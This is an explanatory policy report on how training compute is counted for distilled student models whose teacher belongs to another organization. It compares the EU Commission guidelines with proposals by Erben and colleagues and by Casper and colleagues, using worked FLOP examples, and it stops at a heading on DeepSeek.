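# Attributing training compute when the teacher model belongs to another organization

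## What compute stands behind a student model, and which part its developer cannot see

Attributing training compute means deciding which computations behind an AI model count as that model's own. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Several laws attach duties to models whose training compute exceeds a set figure, on the assumption that developers can count the operations behind their own models. Many developers can count only some of them, because part of their training data came from a stronger model (the teacher) that belongs to another organization. The developer of the new model (the student) does not know how much compute the teacher used and cannot report it.

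### Why laws count operations

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model receives text in small units called tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. More parameters and more tokens both require more operations and tend to give a better model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, finds a strong link between compute and next-token prediction, and a weaker one between compute and performance averaged over many tasks. It describes compute as an unreliable predictor of performance on any single task. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accordingly describe training compute as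 an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

Regulators accept training compute as an imperfect measure because it is convenient. A developer can calculate it while planning a training run, before there is a model to test. Outsiders can check it against the chips and hours used, without seeing trade secrets. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so the duties apply mostly to companies that can afford them.

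A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a model falls under legal duties. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the model's provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, protect it against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. In the United States, *California SB 53* (2025) uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, describes the definitions in New York and Illinois as materially identical. The Illinois law and New York's amended one take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

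There is disagreement about where to set the compute threshold. Erben and colleagues wanted the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP because they expected 10^25 to catch too many older and harmless models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10^25. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4 that most of the Claude models released this year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

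### What passes from teacher to student

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, as Anthropic notes in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and a competitor can use the same technique to acquire abilities for a fraction of the time and cost of developing them.

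The teacher's outputs come in two forms, text and token probabilities (called soft labels in the literature). At every step, a language model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary and then picks one. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.08, with the remainder spread over thousands of other tokens. If the teacher picks "Canberra", the text contains only that word, while the soft labels also show that "Sydney" was the second most likely, so a student trained on them gets more information from each token.

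A full set of the teacher's probabilities contains many thousands of numbers per token, and a developer that wants them will normally run the teacher itself, alongside the student. Text, by contrast, is a file that anyone can buy, store, mix with other text and pass on. Training data written by a model is called synthetic data, including data that others store and reuse. Most of the difficulty in attributing training compute concerns text, because text is easy to transfer between organizations.

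### Two formulas

When a model processes one token, it multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running sum. That makes about two operations per parameter, and the whole sweep is called a forward pass. Generating text requires nothing else, so:

generation compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The rate is the same whether the teacher generates new text or only assigns probabilities to existing text.

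Training adds a backward pass, which works out how far each parameter contributed to the error. It costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Two operations and four make six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Here too, only the active parameters count. The formula leaves out some computation that grows with text length, but the omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while Erben and colleagues report 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%.

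The Commission's guidelines illustrate the training formula with a language model that has 3.8 billion parameters and trains on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

A hypothetical teacher with 100 billion active parameters that writes 10 billion tokens of answers uses 2 × 100 billion × 10 billion, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP. (Reading the prompts takes the same compute per token, but this example ignores it.) If the Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter model then trains once on those answers, training takes 6 × 3.8 billion × 10 billion, or about 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP. Generating the data therefore takes roughly nine times as much compute as training on it. For a single pass over the data, generation takes more compute than training whenever the teacher has over three times as many active parameters as the student. The gap widens if the developer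 discards some of the answers. If it kept one in ten, the teacher would have to write 100 billion tokens to yield the same 10 billion, using 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

### Three parts of the total

The compute behind a student consists of own training compute (the FLOP spent updating the student's parameters), generation compute (the FLOP the teacher spends producing the student's data) and teacher training compute (the FLOP spent training the teacher). The table continues the example, in which the student trains on its 3.3 trillion ordinary tokens plus all 10 billion tokens the teacher generated. The teacher was trained on 20 trillion tokens.

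| Part | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Own training compute | 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.31 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| Generation compute | 2 × 100 billion × 10 billion | 2 × 10^21 |
| Teacher training compute | 6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 |

The student's own training compute is below even the 10^23 FLOP mark. Adding the generation compute barely changes the total, but adding the teacher's training compute raises it past 10^25 FLOP. The student's legal class would therefore depend entirely on whether the teacher's training compute counts. Generation compute is not always this small. If the teacher had also written all 3.3 trillion ordinary tokens, generation would have taken about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly nine times the student's own training compute.

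The student's developer always knows its own training compute. It chose the number of parameters and tokens, and it can check the result against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. A developer that starts from somebody else's finished model inherits parameters whose earlier training it never saw, but the EU guidelines treat that related problem separately. Slaughter and May, in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, point to fallback thresholds for a modifier that cannot be expected to know or estimate the original model's compute.

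How much the developer knows about the other two parts, teacher training compute and generation compute, depends on whether it owns or runs the teacher. A company that distills its own model has all the figures in its records. A company that downloads another organization's model and runs it on its own machines can count the generation compute exactly, including the compute used for discarded answers, but it knows the teacher training compute only if the owner has published it. A company that neither owns nor runs the teacher has no direct knowledge of either figure.

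### Three cases

**A competitor's API.** An API lets customers send prompts to a model that stays on the provider's servers. The student's developer pays for the answers, or takes them in breach of the terms of service, as Anthropic accused three rival laboratories of doing in February 2026. The developer can count the tokens it received from its own files, but it doesn't know the teacher's number of active parameters, so it cannot complete the generation formula. It cannot use the hardware method either, because the chips belong to someone else. Erben and colleagues name closed models behind an API as a particular limit of that method.

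The developer also can't see the teacher's training compute, because AI companies usually keep it secret from competitors. McCandlish accepted that his December statement would bring a competitive disadvantage, but he gave only an upper limit for most of a year's models and said that some fell well below it. A developer that had trained on Claude's answers could not use that limit to work out the training compute of the particular model it used. The teacher's provider has all the missing numbers.

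When a third party makes a public dataset, it prompts the teacher, filters the answers and publishes the ones it keeps. The student's developer downloads the file and can count the tokens in it, but not the discarded tokens, which may outnumber them. The developer therefore can't fully account for the compute used to generate the data, even if the dataset names its teacher and the teacher's parameter count is public.

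Often the developer does not know which model was the teacher either, so it cannot look up the teacher's training compute. Erben and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, and harder still to guess which model wrote it. Several models may have contributed. To prepare its model Tülu 405B, for example, the research institute AllenAI ran a set of prompts through a pool of external models as well as its own, had another capable model grade the answers, and trained on selected pairs of better and worse ones. A later developer that reused such pairs would need figures for every model in the pool and for the grader. There may be no single organization that has them all, because the dataset's maker knows how much text it discarded, while only the provider of each closed model knows that model's size and training.

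Suppose model A taught model B, B now teaches model C, and B's developer has published B's parameters and training compute. C's developer runs B on its own machines, so it can report the compute used to train C, to generate B's answers, and to train B. It still lacks the compute used to train A and to generate A's training data for B. If A was available only through an API, B's developer never had those figures either, and C's developer has no dealings with A's. Each further link in the chain can add another pair of missing figures. The training compute published for B may or may not include an allowance for A, and readers can't tell which from a bare total.

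### What should count, and who should report it

People who agree on this arithmetic still disagree about which compute should count. A threshold is supposed to identify capable models, and if a student owes much of its ability to a teacher, the student's own training compute understates that ability. This is a reason to count the teacher's compute in some way. But one teacher can supply a thousand students, and a rule that added the teacher's whole training run to each student's total would count the same operations a thousand times. A middle option is to count only the teacher's generation compute, which can at least be tied to identifiable data. An attribution rule makes this choice, and the EU's guidelines already contain one that excludes the teacher's training compute.

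The other dispute is over who should report. The student's developer normally files the compute report, but in all three cases someone else holds the missing numbers. The teacher's provider has figures for its own model but may not know that a customer is training on the model's answers, and in the dataset case the student's developer may never have been its customer. A regulator could estimate the figures itself, but with less information than either the developer or the provider. What a rule counts limits who can report. A student's developer can comply with a rule that covers only its own training compute, but a rule that includes the teacher's compute requires another source for that number. California's statute counts the original training run and later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but does not mention a teacher.

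## The case for leaving the teacher's training out of the count

Erben and colleagues make the fullest argument for ignoring the teacher's training. They belonged to a pool of 15 outside experts that the European Commission's research service assembled to advise on the AI Act. The pool also commented on the Commission's guidelines before publication. The Commission didn't adopt their whole approach and treats synthetic data differently, but it also leaves the teacher's training compute out of the student's total.

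Both had to interpret the same phrase. Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, the 10^25 threshold applies to the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model. The only further guidance is in recital 111, one of the explanatory statements that precede the Act's articles. It extends cumulative compute to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", with pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Generation compute is plainly on that list. Teacher training compute is harder to fit under the wording, because a company normally trains a teacher to improve the teacher, and may never hear of the student. (A company that trains a very large model only in order to distill it would be an exception.)

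### A test for what counts

Erben and colleagues presume that computation counts if it contributes directly to parameter updates in the final model. For doubtful techniques they ask two questions:

1. Does the operation itself change parameters of the finished model?
2. Does it produce training inputs that depend on the model's current state?

If either answer is yes, the developer counts the computation. Otherwise it leaves the computation out.

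Erben and colleagues' example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows most clearly why they ask about the model's current state. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP. Training the network on the resulting move took about 10^11 FLOP, some 500 times less. The search changed no parameters, so counting only parameter updates would miss over 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues count the search because the moves it found depended on how well the network played at that moment, and would have lost much of their value as training data for a different network.

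A teacher's training updated the teacher's parameters, not the student's, and it normally ended before the student existed, so it can't have depended on the student's state. Generating a file of the teacher's answers in advance also neither updates the student's parameters nor depends on its state. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend excluding both the compute used to train models that generate reusable data and the compute used to generate that data. The student's developer still counts the compute it uses to train on the data.

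They base their measurement method on a 2024 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium that works on AI safety standards. They describe the brief as a consensus among several leading AI developers and follow most of its technical advice, but add to it because they think it doesn't fully deal with the word "cumulative" or with newer training methods. They also want each developer to estimate its total training compute twice, once from hardware records and once from parameters and tokens, so that a regulator can compare the results.

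### Why synthetic text resembles any other dataset

Erben and colleagues accept that synthetic data can make a student more capable, but they argue that generating reusable text is closer to making a dataset than to training a model. The text keeps its value after the training run, so its owner can store it, sell it or train a different model on it next year. The same is true of text that people wrote, and no regulator adds the work of an encyclopedia's editors to the compute of a model trained on the encyclopedia.

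A rule that counted generation compute would also have to account for rejected answers. A developer might use a teacher to generate 10 answers to each prompt, or 100, and keep only the best. The resulting datasets could look identical, although the second took ten times as much compute per answer kept. For many datasets, the compute figures for the teachers themselves are also missing. Erben and colleagues cite UltraFeedback, a preference dataset whose makers used 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute.

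These are problems of missing information, and better reporting could reduce them. Erben and colleagues also have an argument that would apply even if every teacher's provider published its training compute and every dataset maker kept perfect records. A regulator would still need to know how much of the teacher's training compute contributed to the quality of the particular answers that the student learned from. Even if an experiment showed that the answers raised the student's average score, nobody has a reliable way to convert that gain into FLOP. A teacher trained with 10^25 FLOP might write arithmetic exercises no better than those of a teacher trained with a tenth as much.

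This argument is strong against any rule that assigns the student a "fair share" of the teacher's training, because there is no measurement to take a share of. It is weaker against a rule that openly adopts a convention, such as counting all of the teacher's training or none of it. Laws often rely on conventions, including the 10^25 threshold. Counting none has the advantage that every developer can do it.

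Another argument for leaving out the teacher's training is equal treatment. One company may generate synthetic data with its own teacher, while a competitor buys similar data from outside. Erben and colleagues think the measurement method should treat the two alike, since both companies train on the data and benefit from its quality. If a rule counted a teacher only when its compute was known, a company that owned its teacher and kept good records would report a larger total than one that bought data from a provider that didn't disclose its teacher's compute.

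Erben and colleagues class good synthetic data with other improvements that let a developer reach a given ability with less compute, and they would instead have regulators account for such improvements when reviewing the threshold. Developers would then not have to trace where an improvement came from. But the threshold applies to everyone, so if regulators lowered it because students of strong teachers had become more capable, they would also catch developers who had used no teacher. For a single capable model below the threshold, Erben and colleagues point to the Commission's separate power to designate a model by its capabilities.

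### Tülu 405B

Erben and colleagues apply their test to Tülu 405B, an AllenAI model whose developers collected answers from a pool of external models. They consider one late stage of its training, direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt to train the model to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. The developer keeps a fixed copy of the model from before this stage, called the reference model, to measure how far the probabilities have moved.

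AllenAI selected its pairs from the graded answers, some of which the reference model had written, and then computed the probability that the reference model gave to each answer. During training, the model being trained computed its own probabilities for the same answers, and the program used the difference between the two models' probabilities to update the parameters.

| What the process produces | Why it is in or out | Counts? |
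|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Other developers can reuse them | No |
| Answers from the external models and the reference model | Other developers can reuse them | No |
| Grades and selected pairs | Other developers can reuse them | No |
| The reference model's probabilities | Of no use for training a different model | Yes |
| The trained model's own probabilities | Part of the training step | Yes |

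The compute included in the count is easy to calculate. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, and the reference model's forward pass adds two. With 405 billion parameters and about 150 million tokens, the total is 8 × 405 billion × 150 million, or roughly 5 × 10^20 FLOP. Training the original model took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, around 80,000 times as much.

An amount this small would not even need separate tracking. Erben and colleagues let developers skip detailed records for operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. They make an exception for the regulator's requests because techniques similar to DPO can greatly improve specific abilities with very little compute. In this case, DPO raised the model's average score from 58.2 to 61.2.

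The case also shows that the test doesn't quite work as worded. The reference model is an earlier state of the model AllenAI was training, so the answers it wrote depended on that model's state and should count under a literal reading. Erben and colleagues exclude them because somebody else could train on the graded pairs. In practice, the decision depends on whether the output is reusable, and dependence on the model's state is mostly a sign that it isn't.

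Tülu 405B is limited evidence for the exclusion. It shows that a developer can apply the rule to a complicated process and get a definite number. It doesn't show how much compute the rule leaves out, because Erben and colleagues give no estimate for the external models or the grader. It also doesn't include a comparison with a model that learned the same things without outside help.

### Why soft labels count

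Erben and colleagues treat soft labels, the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, differently, and list distillation with them among the processes that a developer should count. If the teacher is frozen, meaning its parameters no longer change, they count only its inference, not its training.

One argument for leaving out the teacher's training is that soft labels usually belong to one training run. The teacher processes the same text as the student, and the training program compares their probabilities to update the student's parameters. On this view, the result is an inseparable part of that run, and another developer could not easily reuse it.

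The difference can be large. In the example from the previous section, the 3.8-billion-parameter student used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for its own training. If a teacher with 100 billion active parameters supplies soft labels for 3.3 trillion tokens, its inference takes 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP and the student's total rises to about 7.4 × 10^23. If the same teacher instead writes 3.3 trillion tokens of reusable text, it performs the same number of operations, but the student's total stays at 7.5 × 10^22.

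The 20% exception wouldn't remove the soft labels from this count. When a teacher labels every token that the student trains on, the teacher's share of the total compute is 2T ÷ (2T + 6S), where T and S are the active parameters of the teacher and the student. That share reaches 20% when the teacher is three-quarters the size of the student, and most teachers are larger than that. A developer that uses soft labels only for a small final stage of training could still fall under the exception.

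The boundary between soft labels and text is probably less firm than these examples suggest. If the student writes an answer and the teacher then assigns probabilities to it, the teacher's output depends on the student's current state. But if the teacher assigns probabilities to a fixed collection of web pages, those probabilities depend only on the pages and the teacher. A developer with enough storage could save them and use them to train a second student with the same vocabulary. Text from a teacher can also depend on the student's state. For example, a developer might test its student every day and get new answers from a teacher only where the student had failed. Erben and colleagues call this kind of selection active learning and count it as dependent on the model's state.

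They list distillation as an unresolved measurement problem and call for it to be considered separately. Their treatment of soft labels is easier to defend on practical grounds, since a developer that uses soft labels normally runs the teacher itself and can count the teacher's operations.

### What the Commission decided

Paragraph 118, in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 18, 2025), gives "training compute" two meanings. For the 10^23 mark, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, a developer counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. For the 10^25 threshold, the developer counts cumulative compute.

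Cumulative compute is the wider of the two. The European Commission's general rule is that providers should include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Taken alone, this rule would cover much of the teacher's compute, so the paragraphs that follow matter more than the rule.

Under paragraph 120, a provider that uses synthetic data that is not publicly accessible should count the forward passes that generated it, including those for discarded answers. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. This follows recital 111 more closely than the opposite approach, which Erben and colleagues recommend. They concede that the recital's mention of synthetic data generation weighs against their position.

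Paragraph 122 allows a provider to leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, on the ground that such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. The provider may also leave out the compute used to train "parent model(s) used in distillation", the Commission's term for teachers, even if the parent is an earlier form of the student. The same applies to training auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score a model's answers during training.

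The Commission gives a reason for exempting public data but none for exempting the teacher's training. The reasons Erben and colleagues give would fit, as would the wording of recital 111, but the Commission doesn't explicitly adopt either. The exemption therefore looks like an exception to the general rule, since few people would deny that a teacher's training contributed to what the student can do.

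The table compares the two approaches, with the Commission's two counts in separate columns.

| Computation | Erben and colleagues | Commission, 10^23 mark | Commission, 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own training compute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Teacher's inference for soft labels | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Generation compute, private text | No | No | Yes |
| Generation compute, public text | No | No | No |
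| Teacher training compute | No | No | No |

The entry is unclear because the Commission doesn't explain what contributes "directly" to parameter updates. Erben and colleagues use almost the same phrase and take it to cover soft labels. A regulator who read the phrase more narrowly would count only the student's forward and backward passes.

### The three cases under the guidelines

Paragraph 120 doesn't distinguish between a teacher that the developer runs and one that belongs to another organization. Answers that a competitor's API returns to a single customer are not publicly accessible, so under the guidelines the student's developer should count the compute that generated them. But the developer doesn't have that number, because it doesn't know the teacher's size.

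The European Commission softens this in paragraph 123, which lets a provider use any estimation method if, in the provider's best judgment, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must document its assumptions and the uncertainty. The 30% margin applies to the total, so how much it helps depends on the size of the unknown part.

Suppose a student's own training took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and its developer bought one trillion tokens through an API from a teacher that it guesses has 500 billion active parameters. Estimated generation compute is then 2 × 500 billion × 1 trillion, or 10^24 FLOP, and the reported total is 9 × 10^24. The permitted error is 2.7 × 10^24, so the estimate would still be within the margin if the teacher had 1.85 trillion active parameters, 3.7 times the developer's guess. The true total would then be 1.17 × 10^25, above the threshold. The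 annex has no rule for an estimate whose margin extends across the threshold.

The margin helps less when most of the compute belongs to the teacher. If the developer's own training took 2 × 10^24 FLOP and it estimates generation compute at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the permitted error is 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The estimate then stays within the margin only if the teacher is at most 40% larger than the developer guessed.

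For most students, though, the unknown generation compute wouldn't change the legal result. A teacher with 500 billion active parameters uses about 10^12 FLOP per token, so it would have to generate ten trillion tokens to reach the 10^25 threshold by itself. A developer that buys a few billion tokens adds a few times 10^21 FLOP, which is negligible. Generation compute matters only to a developer that is already close to the threshold or that buys text on an enormous scale. Perhaps the best practical argument for the Commission's compromise is that generation compute is hard to know but usually small, whereas the teacher's training compute would often decide the student's class on its own.

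When the teacher's answers come from a public dataset, the student's developer counts only the compute it uses to train on them. It doesn't have to identify the teacher, estimate the teacher's size or find out how many answers the dataset's maker rejected. This is the only one of the three cases in which the guidelines remove the reporting problem entirely.

The exemption depends on whether the data is public, not on who generated it. If a company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a student and 3 × 10^24 to generate private data for it, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the company must notify the Commission. If the same data were publicly accessible, the total would be 8 × 10^24, which is below the compute threshold. The model would be the same in both cases, hence the objection that the rule contains a loophole. The Commission's reason for the exemption also applies to only some of the developers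 who can use it. A developer who finds a file online may be unable to tell whether a model wrote it, but a company that generated the file knows that a model did.

The annex doesn't define "publicly accessible", so it is unclear whether a dataset qualifies if users must register or accept a restrictive license. It also doesn't specify when the dataset must be published. A dataset's maker will normally publish only the answers it kept, but the exemption probably still covers the compute used to generate the rejected ones, because the Commission treats that compute as part of producing the selected answers.

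If model A taught model B and B now teaches C, the developer of C counts the compute used to train C and the compute B used to write any private data for C. The developer excludes B's training compute because B is a parent model, and excludes all of A's compute. Any compute A used to generate private data for B belongs in B's total, and C's developer doesn't have to ask about it. The missing figures therefore don't accumulate with each generation.

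The result is different if C inherits B's parameters as well as its text. Under paragraph 121, a provider that starts from existing weights (the trained values of a model's parameters) includes the compute used to train them. The same applies to models made by merging others, for which Erben and colleagues propose their own rules.

### How the text changed in 2025

The Commission's first version was less favorable to developers who use synthetic data. In its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 22 to May 22, 2025), the AI Office (the Commission department that supervises these models) proposed counting synthetic data generation as "directly feeding into the training of the model". The proposal did not exempt public data, so a developer that downloaded a synthetic dataset would have had to estimate the compute used to generate it.

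The AI Office recognized that a provider may have used somebody else's model, or obtained the data from a third party, and may not know how many outputs were rejected. It proposed to accept "reasonable estimates" in such cases, as long as the provider documented its method. It also proposed to accept approximations that changed a result by less than 5%. The final guidelines have the public-data exemption and the general 30% margin instead of a special allowance for third-party data.

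The draft clearly counted the compute a teacher used to generate text, but it didn't address the compute used to train the teacher, and it didn't mention distillation in this context. It required providers to include the original training compute when they combined smaller models or reused existing parameters. A reader could extend that principle to a teacher, but the wording covered parameters, not text. The draft also excluded activities before the main training run, such as research and smaller test runs, and a teacher's training would usually come before that run too. The final version settled the question by listing parent models among the exclusions.

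The AI Office had also proposed a lower threshold for general-purpose models, 10^22 FLOP, which the Commission raised to 10^23. The Commission said that several of the small models the first figure was based on were research projects by non-commercial groups and didn't represent the models the law should cover. The change particularly affects student models because many are small. The example student in this section, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, would have been above the proposed threshold but is below the final one.

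The law firm DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes the final rule differently. In discussing the 10^23 mark, it advises that the count for a distilled model must include the FLOP of the original model. The annex doesn't support this. For the 10^23 mark, paragraph 118 limits the count to compute that contributes directly to updates in the model concerned, and a teacher's training updates a different model. For the 10^25 threshold, paragraph 122 explicitly excludes the training of parent models. The advice is therefore mistaken for a student that learns only from a teacher's text. It would be closer to the annex for a student that starts from some of the teacher's own weights, since paragraph 121 includes the training of those weights in the cumulative count.

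### Disclosure and enforcement

A developer that leaves the teacher's training out of its compute count may still have to name the teacher. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025. In the template, providers state whether they generated synthetic data, or had others generate it for them, including for distillation. If they did, they also name any general-purpose models on the market that produced the data.

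This gives regulators and the public the teacher's identity, but no FLOP figure. The question is also about data that the provider generated or commissioned, so it doesn't clearly cover a synthetic dataset that a third party made and published. And the Commission usually won't consider a student below 10^23 FLOP a general-purpose model, in which case its developer doesn't have to provide a summary.

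The counting rules are part of guidelines on how the European Commission interprets the AI Act and will enforce it. They are not law, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. A court that gave more weight to recital 111 could reject the exemption for public data, because the recital mentions synthetic data generation without exempting public data. The exclusion of the teacher's training looks safer, since neither the article nor the recital mentions that training. The Commission may also change its list as technology evolves, as it warns in paragraph 122.

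It had not done so by April 2026, when the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* still presented the July 2025 text as current. The Commission's answers to common questions still gave 10^25 FLOP as the threshold, while noting that the Commission must adjust the figure when technological developments make this necessary.

Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. Since then the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler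 infers from the requests that the AI Office expects companies to have checked their models against the criteria for general-purpose models and systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties.

A company needs a compute total to check itself against the systemic-risk criteria, so a student model's developer that is asked to do so may have to explain how it treated the teacher's training compute. There is no public sign yet that the AI Office has challenged any developer's answer. In its best-known inquiries this autumn, the Commission instead questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November.

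## The case for counting the teacher, by estimate or by status

If a rule leaves out the teacher's training, a company can easily stay below a compute threshold. It can train a very large model, use it to generate training data, and release only a smaller student whose own training took little compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, call this the distillation loophole and doubt that a standard can achieve much if it leaves the loophole open. They would have developers count all the compute used to produce the finished model, including the compute used to train a teacher.

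Erben and colleagues want a counting rule that every developer can apply in the same way. Casper and colleagues disagree with them partly because they expect some developers to rearrange their work to suit the rule. If only the final training run counts, a developer can lower its count by moving work into data preparation, a teacher or a discarded branch of training, without making the finished model less capable. Casper and colleagues criticize the Frontier Model Forum's brief, which Erben and colleagues largely follow, for permitting this. They credit the European Commission's 2025 draft with counting teachers, although its wording covered only the data a teacher generates, and the final guidelines exclude the teacher's training.

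### What a developer would count

Casper and colleagues count the compute and technical costs a developer incurs through its own activities, purchases and partnerships. Data preparation, training and testing count, but staff time and buying hardware do not. Legal entities in a formal partnership count as one developer, so a company can't leave out a teacher by having a partner train it. Purchases include queries to another provider's model, so answers from a competitor's API count too.

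They exempt open resources that a developer obtains for free. One reason is that records of where open models and datasets came from are often inconsistent. The other is that anyone can obtain these resources with no effort, so they set a minimum level of capability that any developer can start from. A public synthetic dataset would therefore add nothing to the student's total beyond the compute used to train on it. A developer that downloads an open model and runs it as a teacher would count the compute used to run the model but not the compute used to train it.

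The second reason is weaker than the first. It makes sense if a threshold is meant to show which developers are ahead. But if the threshold is meant to identify models that could do serious harm, it matters less whether others could have built the same model from the same free materials.

The exemption also creates a loophole, because a developer could publish a half-finished component and then exclude its compute from the total. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators may want to count anything the developer released shortly before it began work on the new model, for example within six months. This rule would cover the company in the previous section that avoided the 10^25 threshold by publishing synthetic data that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to generate, if it published the data within that period.

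Casper and colleagues would have developers count the compute of teachers they own, but not of teachers whose answers are already public. Suppose one company buys answers from a closed model and puts them online, and another company, with no agreement between them, trains on the file. The second company has obtained an open resource for free, so it counts neither the compute used to generate the answers nor any of the compute used to train the teacher.

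When a closed provider reveals nothing, Casper and colleagues would let the developer make a reasonable estimate from context and the market price of compute, much as accountants estimate the fair value of an asset that has no listed price. The developer would have to defend the estimate in an itemized report. The entry for each activity would describe its purpose, identify any open resources, justify the assumptions and show the calculation. For answers bought from a teacher model, an entry might give the teacher's name, the number of tokens, the price paid and the assumed number of active parameters. A regulator that received such entries from several customers of the same teacher could at least check whether their assumptions agreed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that this reporting adds to the regulatory burden and that sending sensitive information to regulators creates a security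 risk.

### How much of the teacher a customer would carry

Casper and colleagues clearly count all of the teacher's training when a developer trains its own teacher, but they are much less clear about a developer that buys answers from another organization's model. Their main principle covers what the developer itself "expends", and a customer doesn't expend the compute that went into training the teacher. When they discuss closed providers, they mention only the compute that a query uses, which is generation compute. Yet they define the distillation loophole as training on a teacher's outputs without accounting for the teacher's training, and this definition fits a customer as well as an owner.

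The choice makes a very large difference. Take the student from the earlier examples, which has 3.8 billion parameters and trains on 10 billion tokens from a teacher that took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Suppose the teacher generates 10 trillion tokens for all its customers before the provider retires it, so this customer receives 0.1% of its output.

| What the customer counts, besides its own training | Student's total in FLOP |
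|---|---|
| Generation compute only | 7.7 × 10^22 |
| Generation compute and 0.1% of the teacher's training | 8.9 × 10^22 |
| Generation compute and all of the teacher's training | 1.2 × 10^25 |

The largest total is more than 150 times the smallest. Counting only generation compute fits the word "expends" best, but it leaves most of the loophole open. Counting all of the teacher's training closes the loophole but counts the same operations again for every customer. A proportional share avoids this double counting, but it hardly changes the student's total, and nobody can calculate it until the teacher is retired. It would also make a student's legal class depend on how much other customers used its teacher, which has nothing to do with what the student learned.

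One objection to any estimate is that it can look more precise than it is, because a developer multiplies several guesses and reports the product as though someone had measured it. How serious this is depends on what the developer is estimating. If the developer counts only generation compute and the teacher is ten times larger than assumed, the true total is about 9.5 × 10^22 instead of 7.7 × 10^22, still under the 10^23 mark. If the developer counts all of the teacher's training and its estimate is 20% too low, the reported total falls to 9.7 × 10^24, and a model that belongs above the 10^25 threshold appears to be below it. Itemized reports would show which figure was a guess but wouldn't make it more accurate, so even a careful developer acting in good faith could report a total on the wrong side of the threshold.

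### A separate threshold for cost

Casper and colleagues also recommend a spending threshold that applies independently of the FLOP threshold. Model-written text is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while human-written text is expensive but takes none, so a developer facing only one threshold could avoid it by switching between them. Each measure can also fill gaps in the other. For example, a customer may not know how much compute a provider used to answer its queries, but it has invoices that an auditor can check.

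Counting spending also partly settles how much of the teacher's training to attribute to each customer. A provider that hopes to recover its training costs will include some of them in its prices, so a customer that counts its API bill counts part of those costs without anyone having to calculate the share. But the amounts are small. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens cost $100,000, and a developer would have to buy 10 trillion tokens to spend $100 million. Casper and colleagues don't propose a figure for the threshold. It would have to be very low for API spending alone to reach it, and would then cover many developers who had never used a teacher.

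Some legislators have considered using cost alone. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would apply to developers that spend $100 million a year, with at least $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

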